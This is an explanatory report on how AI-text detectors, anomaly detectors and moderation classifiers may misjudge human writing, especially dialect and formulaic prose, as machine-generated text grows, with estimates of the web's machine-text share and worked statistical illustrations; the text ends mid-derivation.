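# How anomaly detection and moderation treat human writing when most data is machine-generated

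## What does an automated filter treat as normal?

An automated text filter is a program that passes a piece of writing, blocks it or flags it for review. Websites use filters against spam and abuse, schools and publishers use them to look for work that a chatbot wrote, and companies that build language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) use them to clean training data. Every filter relies on some picture of ordinary text, which its builders derive from examples. A growing share of the available examples is machine text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote. If machine text came to make up most of the examples, filters might start to treat human writing as the exception, probably beginning with writing in a minority dialect or an unusual personal style. The risk depends a good deal on the kind of filter.

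### One essay and one post

A student might write an essay in plain words and five tidy paragraphs, with "in conclusion" where a reader expects it. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, mention a similar student, who pointed to her own "formulaic" style after her professor wrongly accused her of using AI. Another person might write a post in African American English, which has a consistent grammar of its own and more than 30 million speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reproduces a real Twitter post that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes" and continues "Imma stay in my room".

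An AI-text detector labels a text as human-written or machine-written. The simplest kind measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, flags text that is too predictable, and needs no training of its own. Other detectors are trained classifiers. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes one trained to tell human texts from "mirrors", which are texts with closely matching content written by language models. Its developers then run the classifier over a large pool of human writing, collect the texts it wrongly labels as machine-written, and add these, with new mirrors, to the training set. A predictability test could wrongly flag the essay. It should not flag the post, because language models predict the post's grammar badly. A trained classifier may still flag the post, since its human examples may include very little like it.

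An anomaly detector models typical text and flags whatever departs from it, without classifying text as human or machine. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) start with a collection in which all or most texts follow an unknown normal pattern, and the task is to learn whether a new text follows it too. In most of their detectors, a language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another. A second procedure then scores a new text by how far it is from the others, for instance by its distance to the third-nearest text in the collection.

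A filter therefore treats as normal whatever makes up most of the collection. In one of Xiao and Fan's tests, which uses emails from the energy company Enron, "normal" meant mail from two very busy accounts and "anomalous" meant mail from accounts with a single message. They also list unusual language styles and irregular grammar, along with abusive content, as forms an anomaly can take. A filter could therefore flag the post in any collection of mostly standard English, even if its message is harmless. The essay would pass among other essays but stand out among casual posts.

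A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples to identify posts that break a platform's rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers one to outside developers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples among the classifier's training data. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

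In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, although dialect should be irrelevant to such a classifier. The post is therefore at risk here as well. OpenAI concedes that its own models may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, because training data commonly contain such bias. To partly correct this, it added template sentences that call a group of people, or an object such as a "black blanket", selfish or foolish. The essay is unlikely to be flagged by moderation unless it is about a subject such as suicide. OpenAI warns that even a refusal to help with something harmful can be flagged if it discusses the harmful content.

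### Perplexity

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. To get the perplexity of a text, take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came, multiply these together, take the root that corresponds to the number of words, and invert the result. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) computes the same quantity by way of logarithms. If the model gave the *T* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>T</sub>, then:

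$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}}$$

Here are two four-word stretches with invented probabilities. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Words | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the other hand | 1/16, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/256 | 4 |
| Imma stay in my | 1/256, 1/32, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/65,536 | 16 |

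A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model predicted words as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In the second row, "Imma" alone accounts for half of the total on the logarithmic scale, so a few unfamiliar forms can greatly raise the perplexity of a short post. A model trained on more African American English would give the same post a lower perplexity.

*Detecting the Machine* tests detectors based on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older families of language models, which assign systematically lower perplexity to machine text than to human text. The detectors invert this figure, so low perplexity becomes a high score for "machine". But people also write predictable, low-perplexity prose. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives some ordinary reasons: a writer working in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary, technical fields encourage standard phrasing,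 and a careful writer may cut the oddities that would have raised the perplexity.

The results for African American English are the opposite. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six language models gave passages in the dialect 2.4 to 5.1 times the perplexity of standard-English versions. These ratios may overstate the effect of dialect, because another language model, Google's Gemini, wrote the standard versions, so the comparison is partly between human and machine text.

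### Counting the errors

Schnell works through an imaginary detector and 10,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 1%. His figures fill this table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All essays | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the fraction of innocent items that the filter flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Recall is the fraction of a given class that the filter identifies correctly, which for machine-written essays is 95 of 100, or 95%. Precision is the fraction of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 95 of 590, or about 16%. Although the detector correctly classifies 95% of each class, an instructor who acted on every flag would be wrong about five times in six.

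Recall is ambiguous unless the class is specified. In the table, recall for *human* essays is 9,405 of 9,900, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) leave the class unclear. They ran four openly available detectors on human-written texts, and all four had lower recall on African American English than on standard English, in one case 0.71 against 0.97. They interpret low recall as human writing mistaken for machine text, which would mean that dialect posts are flagged more often. But they also describe precision as reliability in identifying machine text, which is inconsistent with that interpretation. The result is therefore little more than a reason to suspect that trained detectors flag the dialect more often.

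All these rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags a text. Raising it wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text, a trade-off that *DACTYL* (2025) describes for its own detectors. *Detecting the Machine* uses the threshold that maximises the recall of machine text minus the false-positive rate, while *MELD* (2026) derives thresholds from 22,190 calibration examples in nine registers, or kinds of writing. The variety of calibration texts matters because a single threshold can be stricter on some kinds of writing than on others. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that false-positive rates under a single pooled threshold differed greatly between kinds of text, and concluded that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test.

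### When the data change

Distribution shift means that the data a system processes in use differ from the data its builders had. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses notation that helps show where the two can differ, with *q* for the share of each class, *P* for the distribution of texts within a class, and a separate term for the true probability that a given text is machine-made.

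The mix of classes can change while everything else stays the same. If a machine had written half of Schnell's 10,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 4,750 machine essays and wrongly flag 250 human ones. Its precision would be 95% instead of 16%, though its recall and false-positive rate would not change.

The texts within a class can also change, as when a detector built on web pages is applied to poems, or when a new language model writes differently from the old one. *DACTYL* reports that one classifier's low threshold produced a false-positive rate above 90% on another dataset. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes two off-the-shelf detectors applied to reviews of conference papers. One labelled nearly every sentence as machine text and the other labelled none, regardless of the true share. The suggested explanation,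 which nobody tested separately, is a mismatch between general web text and conference reviews.

Zeng and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where the texts differ between training and use but the class shares and true labels stay fixed. Let *D* be the Pearson χ² divergence, which measures how far the human texts in training lie from the full range of human writing, and let *q*<sub>H</sub> be the share of human texts. If *D* is large, then for any chosen margin Δ there is a classifier whose loss (its average penalty for wrong or unsure answers) is within Δ of the best possible in training but more than 0.9 × *q*<sub>H</sub> × (*D* + 1) × Δ above the best possible in use. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a classifier, but the *DACTYL* result suggests that something like it does occur.

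Finally, the meaning of a label can change while the texts stay the same. A platform may rewrite its harassment rule overnight. The label "AI-written" is even less stable. Schnell asks whether it covers text whose grammar a chatbot corrected, or text in which a person wrote every sentence from a chatbot's outline. A detector learns whichever definition its training labels used, so a university that defines the term differently will get wrong flags even if the detector reproduces those labels perfectly.

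### Two opposite errors

The essay and the post illustrate two kinds of error. A filter can flag a text as too predictable, because it resembles machine text, or as too unusual, because it departs from what the filter treats as normal. Perplexity can be used to flag either kind. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 automated filters that developers use to clean training data for language models. Some of those filters score text by perplexity and are more likely to discard it when the score is high, whereas AI-text detectors are more likely to flag text when the score is low. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. A detector may therefore flag an essay with very low perplexity that a training-data filter would keep, while a post in dialect may pass the detector but be removed from the training data.

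Changes that keep detectors from mistaking human writing for machine text can make other filters more likely to discard it as abnormal. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of essays by non-native writers. The essays' perplexity rose, and AI-text detectors wrongly flagged far fewer of them. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would have been more likely to reject the essays after the change.

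So a study showing that detectors wrongly flag second-language writers is not evidence that filters reject unusual writing. If anything, it suggests that a filter trained to treat machine text as normal would tend to accept these writers' work. It is also hard to tell from a wrong flag alone what caused it. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to spot GPT-2 text on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. Lower perplexity raised the chance of a flag. But the detector flagged posts from autism forums slightly more often than general posts (1.9% against 1.5%), even though their perplexity was, if anything, a little higher, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation. Ghimire's toxicity gap also has more than one possible cause. The dialect may have been rare in the training data, or annotators may have labelled it harshly, and the average scores are not enough to separate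 the two.

When most text is machine-generated, the main worry is that a filter will flag human writing as too unusual. A trained AI-text detector learns from labelled human and machine examples in proportions its builders choose. In *MELD*, human examples make up half of every training batch, whatever their proportion on the web. An anomaly detector lacks this protection because it learns from a collection on the assumption that most of it is normal. If most of the collection is machine text, the detector will treat machine text as normal.

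Zeng and colleagues deliberately built a detector that treats machine text as normal. One version computes the centre of a set of machine-text embeddings and scores a new text by its distance from that centre, with a larger distance indicating human writing. They measured an average distance of 0.30 between machine texts, 0.47 between human texts, and 1.60 between the two groups. Their embeddings came from a model trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls similar texts together and may exaggerate the gap. In a second dataset, of text altered to evade detection, human texts were further from one another (0.87) than from the machine texts (0.79), which is consistent with human writing being scattered rather than forming a second compact group.

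In their system, "outlier" only labels human writing and harms nobody. A spam or fraud filter that learned its norm from the same texts would treat the same distance from that norm as grounds for suspicion. Of the human texts, the formulaic essay would probably be one of the least likely to be flagged, and the post about the dishes one of the most likely.

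## How much online text is now machine-generated?

Machine-generated text is still a minority of the web. It makes up about a quarter of all pages, according to the most careful recent estimate, and about half of newly published English articles. The first figure covers everything online on a given day, including pages that are fifteen years old, while the second covers only what people and programs add in a given month. A company that cleans a whole web archive for training data works with something like that accumulated text, but a filter retrained each week on incoming submissions handles only new text.

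### All pages

Most of the estimates use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web roughly once a month. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of its crawls, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They counted pages with text that a language model had written or edited. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, which made up about 42% of the archive.

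Open Pangram, a free AI-text classifier from the company behind the commercial Pangram detector, scored every page. Binoculars, a detector that compares two perplexity measurements, scored only pages with some English.

Counting the flags would have given a poor estimate, because Open Pangram flags some human writing and misses some machine text. Among pages from before 2022, when there was very little machine text online, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues treated nearly all of these flags as errors and used them to estimate false-positive rates for pages of different languages, lengths, domain endings and positions in the web's network of links. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. To measure recall, the share of machine text that the detector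 catches, they used collections of text with known authorship. In one of these, Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine-written English texts. A Bayesian model then estimated the share of machine text that would best account for the flags, given both kinds of error and the uncertainty about each, and weighted every kind of page by how common it is on the web.

The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year.

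Machine text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. The machine-generated share is 11.6% in the most central tier, which has about 900 domains such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least central tier. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, together hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. The share varies even more by domain ending, from 29.5% for .com to about 6% for .edu and .gov. It is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, but the second figure is less reliable because only one detector scored those pages and its recall on them was low.

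Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports a much lower figure from the same archive. They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls, and it flagged 10% of the pages from the July 2026 crawl. The other study's comparable figure, for English-only pages, is 32.8%, about three times as high.

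Part of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Pew set no minimum length and scored the whole body text, so its sample includes many pages with hardly any prose. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they had counted all English captures in this way, their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of them. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. Pew also chose its cut-off score to match the results of a commercial Pangram model, and it reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for machine text that the detector missed. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

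A third study, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), counted whole websites. It classified a site as machine-dominated only if a language model wrote most or all of its informational prose, and its test was designed to exclude sites where a person wrote the text and a model polished it. The study scored 15 pages per site with the detector Binoculars and gave the spread of scores to a second, simpler classifier. By this definition, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were machine-dominated, up from 2.0% in late 2022. *DeGenTWeb* describes this as a lower bound because the free detectors it used miss text from the newest models.

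### New pages

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 a month with no more than one page per site. They ran a commercial Pangram model on the longest paragraph of each English page, provided it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new websites as machine-generated or machine-assisted. Counting large and small sites equally probably raises the figure, given how much machine text Visokay and colleagues found on peripheral sites.

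In the same study, machine-written or machine-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and similarity rose in months with more machine text. Both groups were still very diverse, with average similarities of 0.07 for machine pages and 0.05 for the others on a scale where 1 means identical. Machine pages also scored about twice as high on positive sentiment. The study found no significant link between the monthly amount of machine text and either factual errors or uniformity of style, although 83% of the US adults who answered the survey question on style thought that individual styles were disappearing. The null result on style is weak evidence because there were only about 33 monthly samples and the measure was the overlap in three-character sequences at the start of each page, which would miss most of what a reader means by style.

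The highest figures come from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite. It sampled 55,400 English articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed most of it to AI. The AI-generated share of new articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. It has hardly moved since, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

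Graphite uses a stricter definition than Dolezal and colleagues but reports a higher figure, so the definition can't explain the difference. The gap probably comes from how the pages were selected. Graphite sampled only pages with a publication date and a tag in their code identifying them as articles, which would exclude a hair salon's homepage. Publishers who want search traffic have good reason to add such tags and to produce articles cheaply.

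In Pew's sample, Open Pangram flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, compared with 10% of all pages. The comparison is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also report 35%, but the match may be partly luck, since their figure describes the newest pages in mid-2025 and Pew's covers more than three years of pages.

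| Study | What it counts | Date | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | English sites made up mostly of machine text | January–July 2026 | At least 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 or more characters | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with 500 or more characters | August 2026 | 32.8% |
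| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | January–March 2026 | 49.9% |

### Measuring machine text with AI-text detectors

Every figure in the table depends on AI-text detectors, whose errors this report also examines. If a detector tends to mistake some kind of human writing for machine text, a study that uses it will overestimate the amount of machine text wherever that kind of writing is common. The study will also count machine text as human if it comes from a model the detector fails to recognise.

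Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the detector errs. Some of the flagged pages are machine text that the detector caught, and the rest are human pages that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{recall} \times \text{true share} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Here recall means recall of machine text. Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

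$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Pew's results for .com pages make a convenient example. In the first half of 2021, well before ChatGPT, Open Pangram flagged 1.09% of them, and in the second half 1.04%. Nearly all of these flags must be errors, so the false-positive rate is about 1.07%. In 2026 it flagged 9.35%. Pew did not measure recall, so assume the 72% that Visokay and colleagues found on benchmark texts, at a different cut-off:

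$$\text{true share} = \frac{9.35 - 1.07}{72 - 1.07} = \frac{8.28}{70.93} \approx 11.7\%$$

The estimated machine-generated share would be 9.3% if recall were 90%, and 16.9% if it were 50%. Recall would have to be as low as 29% for the share to reach the 29.5% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for .com. Missed machine text is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies, so the choice of pages must matter a good deal.

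Correcting for detector errors can matter more where machine text is rare. Pew flagged about 0.46% of .edu pages from 2021 and 1.03% from 2026, so nearly half of the recent flags may be false. The correction lowers Graphite's estimate only from 49.9% to 49.6%. Its three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of the articles that its researchers generated for the test. But those test articles were unedited, and real publishers may edit theirs, so the detectors could miss more of them.

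The formula assumes that error rates from old pages and benchmarks still hold on today's web. This is hard to check because nobody has a large sample of recent web pages with known authors. When a detector flags more pages than it used to, there may be more machine text, or human writing may have changed in a way that causes more false positives. Visokay and colleagues allowed each error rate to shift once, after 2021. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% under most variations of that model. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the pilot data which version was correct, so the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty.

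The estimate comes mainly from Open Pangram. The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. Pew also used Open Pangram, Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial model from the same company, and Graphite used another of the company's models as one of its three detectors. Where these studies agree, it may be partly because their detectors make the same mistakes. Of the estimates in the table, only He and Govindan's count of websites, which relies on Binoculars alone, was made without a Pangram model.

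Some evidence doesn't depend on detectors at all. Bestvater and colleagues counted words and punctuation in pages dated after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 55.51 |
| Words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.94 | 26.02 |
| Constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 2.36 |

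The favoured words had more than doubled by early 2024 and then levelled off, while em dashes only began to increase in 2025. This could reflect differences in style between successive models. The counts support the view that machine text has become much more common, but they don't show what percentage of text is machine-generated, and people who read a lot of machine text may pick up some of the same habits. The 2023 starting point is also probably noisy, since few dated pages could have been published after ChatGPT's release by then.

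### The 90% forecast

A widely repeated forecast about machine-generated content comes from *Facing Reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report said that, according to experts, "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". It defined synthetic media as anything generated or manipulated using artificial intelligence, so the forecast covered images, video and sound as well as text.

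Press coverage soon dropped the forecast's qualifications. Harrison quoted the original sentence correctly in *Experts*, but under a headline stating that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* later summarised the forecast as an estimate that 90% "would be" AI-generated.

As a prediction about text, it was far too high. Even among Graphite's articles, the most machine-heavy category in these studies, only half were machine-generated. The original wording is harder to judge, because Europol hedged it with "as much as" and "may be", and none of these studies measured how many online images and videos have had some AI manipulation. On a broad reading, that could include a phone's automatic touch-up of a photo.

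### Where machine output is a majority

Machine output does exceed half of new material in some narrower categories. The music-streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its uploads on peak days, though only 1% to 3% of streams. The machine-generated share of new English articles was 50.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and slightly under half in the next quarter. A filter trained only on such articles would already be learning from data that is about half machine text.

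Machine-generated text makes up a smaller share of what people see online. Axios reports an earlier Graphite analysis in which 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search were human-written, as were 82% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. Machine-dominated sites made up 13.6% of those that He and Govindan found through how-to searches on Bing in 2025. Crawls may also underestimate the share of human writing, because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl.

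Machine-generated pages are still far from a majority of all pages online. If their share kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would pass half in late 2029. Among English pages alone, where the share is rising by 10.8 points a year, it would pass half in spring 2028. These dates are doubtful because new pages can raise the overall share only towards their own machine-generated share. If half of new pages continue to be machine-generated, the overall share will approach one half and stop there, unless human pages disappear from the web faster than machine pages do. However, Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the overall share nearly doubled, which a level share among new articles would not by itself cause. The machine-generated share may still be rising among pages that are not articles, or site owners may be using language models to rewrite their old pages. Neither study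 tests these explanations.

No comparable estimate exists for social media. Visokay and colleagues state that their results do not show how much text on social platforms is machine-generated, because Common Crawl misses many of the large platforms and detectors are unreliable on very short texts. The amount of machine text is therefore least certain in the short posts that moderation systems have to classify.

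## What changes when machine text becomes the majority?

The effects of a machine-text majority would depend on the filter. A filter that flags departures from the average could start flagging human writing. An AI-text detector with a fixed threshold would be as likely as before to flag a given human post, but a larger share of its flags would be correct. A detector that is repeatedly adjusted to minimize errors would flag human writing more often. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate any real filter's error rate.

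### Distance from the average

For the first illustration, suppose a filter gives every post one style score. Human scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Machine scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, so machine text is different and more uniform. The filter has no authorship labels. It computes the mean and standard deviation of all the posts together and flags any post more than three standard deviations from that mean.

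If the machine share is *m*, the pooled mean is 4*m* and the pooled variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

$$(1-m)\times 1^2 \;+\; m\times 0.5^2 \;+\; m(1-m)\times 4^2$$

The first two terms come from the spread within each group. The third comes from the gap between the groups, and it is largest when the groups are equal in size.

When machine posts make up 5% of the data, the pooled mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.31, so the filter flags scores above 4.14 or below −3.74. It flags 39% of machine posts and about 0.01% of human posts. When they make up 95%, the mean is 3.8, the standard deviation is 1.02 and the lower limit is 0.73, so the filter flags about 77% of human posts and almost no machine posts.

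When machine text makes up 50% of posts, the filter flags almost nothing. The gap between the groups raises the standard deviation to 2.15, so the normal range runs from −4.45 to 8.45 and covers both groups. Machine text already makes up about half of new English articles, and a filter of this kind would be useless on that mix but harmless to human writers. At higher machine shares the harm grows quickly, from 2.5% of human posts flagged at 80% to 35% at 90%.

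### The median and the breakdown point

Statisticians often avoid the mean and standard deviation in this kind of work, because a few extreme values can distort both. Robust statistics replaces them with measures that resist bad data. The best known is the median, the middle value when the scores are in order. With the same invented scores, the mean rises steadily as machine text increases, but the median jumps:

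| Machine share | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 45% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

When 40% of posts are machine-generated, the median post is still human-written, though it falls at the upper end of the human range. At 60%, the median post is machine-generated.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines the breakdown point of an estimator as the smallest proportion of corrupted observations that can push the estimate to infinity. A single bad value can do this to the mean if it is large enough, while the median has a breakdown point of one half. That is the highest possible for any estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding 10 to every score adds 10 to the estimate. (An estimator that always returns zero never breaks down, but it ignores the data.) In the illustration, the median can't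 go to infinity because machine scores stay near 4, but once machine text makes up more than half the data, the median describes machine text instead of human writing.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain the limit by symmetry. If half the data is real and the other half has exactly the same shape but lies far away, nothing in the data shows which half is real.

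A robust filter could therefore be worse for human writers than a crude one. Suppose the filter measures distance from the median instead of the mean. It estimates the spread as 1.48 times the median distance from that median, which gives the standard deviation when the data follow a single bell curve. It still flags anything more than three times this spread from the median.

| Machine share | Human posts flagged, using the mean | Human posts flagged, using the median |
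|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 60% | Almost none | 22% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% |

When machine text makes up 5% of the data, the robust filter is much better at finding it, catching 93% instead of 39%. It does this by excluding the minority from its estimate of what is normal, so when human writing becomes the minority, the filter excludes human writing.

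Research on anomaly detection mostly assumes that anomalies are a minority. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) specifies in its problem statement that outliers make up less than half of the data. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, report that studies of contamination, meaning undetected anomalies in the training data, typically test levels between 0% and 20%. In a collection of 57 language and image datasets used for such tests, the median share of anomalies was 5%. Machine text is contamination for a filter meant to learn what human writing looks like, and at about a quarter of web pages, it already exceeds the range these studies usually cover.

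The result in this illustration depends only partly on the gap between the two groups' averages. If machine scores also had a mean of 0 but kept their smaller spread, the mean-based filter would still flag 11% of human posts at a machine share of 95%, because human scores vary more. The effect disappears only if the groups match in both average and spread, in which case the filter would flag about 0.3% of each group at any machine share.

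This filter also judges every post against a single standard of normal, whereas some detectors in Xiao and Fan's tests compare a text only with its nearest neighbours. If 95% of a million posts are machine-generated, 50,000 are still human, and an ordinary human post may well have several of them close by. A nearest-neighbour filter could therefore pass most human writing and flag only the styles that few people share. It would pass the post in African American English if the collection held enough others like it.

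### A fixed threshold

An AI-text detector with a fixed threshold doesn't compare a post with the rest of the stream. For the second illustration, suppose a platform receives one million posts, and its detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 95% on machine text.

| Machine share | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Precision | Risk to each human post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
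| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% | 1% |
| 90% | 855,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% |

As with Schnell's imaginary essays, precision rises only because the mix has changed. For a person who writes a post, nothing has improved.

High precision also makes it harder to notice a bad detector. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, write the relation as follows, with π for the share of the items that really belong to the class the detector is looking for:

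$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Huang and colleagues tested the formula on a program that searched share-price data for the sudden moves that follow official economic announcements. On the US central bank's meeting days, every candidate was a real announcement, so the program's precision was 100% despite its false-positive rate of about 36%. On a set of business days of which about a tenth had a real announcement, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. They write that a test at high prevalence is "close to no evidence" about performance at low prevalence. Recall also differed, at 90% on the meeting days and about two-thirds on the other set.

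The same could happen to an AI-text detector. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram had a 4.5% false-positive rate on old English pages, at a threshold that gave 1% on benchmark texts. If the rate in the illustration rises from 1% to 4.5%, precision at a machine share of 10% falls from 91% to 70%, and someone would probably notice. At a machine share of 90%, precision falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, although the detector wrongly flags 4,500 people's posts instead of 1,000.

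An institution whose data is mostly machine-generated has good reason to trust its flags. About one flag in 12 is wrong when the machine share is 10%, compared with one in 856 when it is 90%. Research on alarm systems suggests that people respond to such a difference. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reviews studies in which operators who met many false alarms became slower and less likely to respond, and those who trusted a system more relied on it more. The paper's own experiment, in which 80 students sorted simulated factory products with the help of an automatic warning, also found that trust went with reliance. The better of the two systems tested was right in 90% of its warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat one that was right 99.9% of the time, though they might well stop checking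 its flags.

Appeals would also become less believable. Suppose everyone who is wrongly flagged appeals, and one in a hundred of those correctly flagged also appeals, falsely claiming to have written the post. When 10% of posts are machine-written, 9,000 of the 9,950 appeals are honest, but when 90% are, only 1,000 of 9,550 are. A reviewer who rejected every appeal would then be right about nine times in ten, but would wrongly reject all 1,000 honest appeals.

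### Human reviewers shift too

A fixed threshold in the software doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of wrong accusations if people make the final decision. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave 758 mammograms to radiologists who didn't know that half came from women with cancer. These radiologists wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women and found 81% of the cancers. The radiologists who had originally read the same images in ordinary screening had wrongly recalled 2% and found 61%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the study gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold.

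The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists did the two readings, and those in the experiment had no earlier images or patient histories, which may have caused some of the extra false alarms. But when the same readers saw scores from an AI system whose threshold came from ordinary screening, their wrong recalls fell to 14%, reversing part of the change. A moderator who spends the day removing machine text could similarly start wrongly removing more human writing, and a tool with a fixed threshold might partly counteract this.

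### A retuned threshold

Operators may also move the threshold on purpose. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, advises practitioners to set thresholds using their own base rate, the share of machine content in what they receive. This protects people when machine content is rare. The study calculates that at a base rate of 1%, nearly nine in ten alerts from one combined detector would be false, which is a good reason for a stricter threshold. But the same advice leads to a looser threshold when machine content is common.

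The third illustration derives the threshold that makes the fewest errors in total. Take all the posts with a particular score *x*. If the detector flags them, it makes an error on the human ones, which are a proportion (1 − *m*) × *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) of all posts, where *f*<sub>H</sub> is the curve of human scores. If it leaves them alone, it makes an error on the machine ones, *m* × *f*<sub>M</sub>(*x*). It should therefore flag whenever:

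$$m\, f_M(x) > (1-m)\, f_H(x)$$

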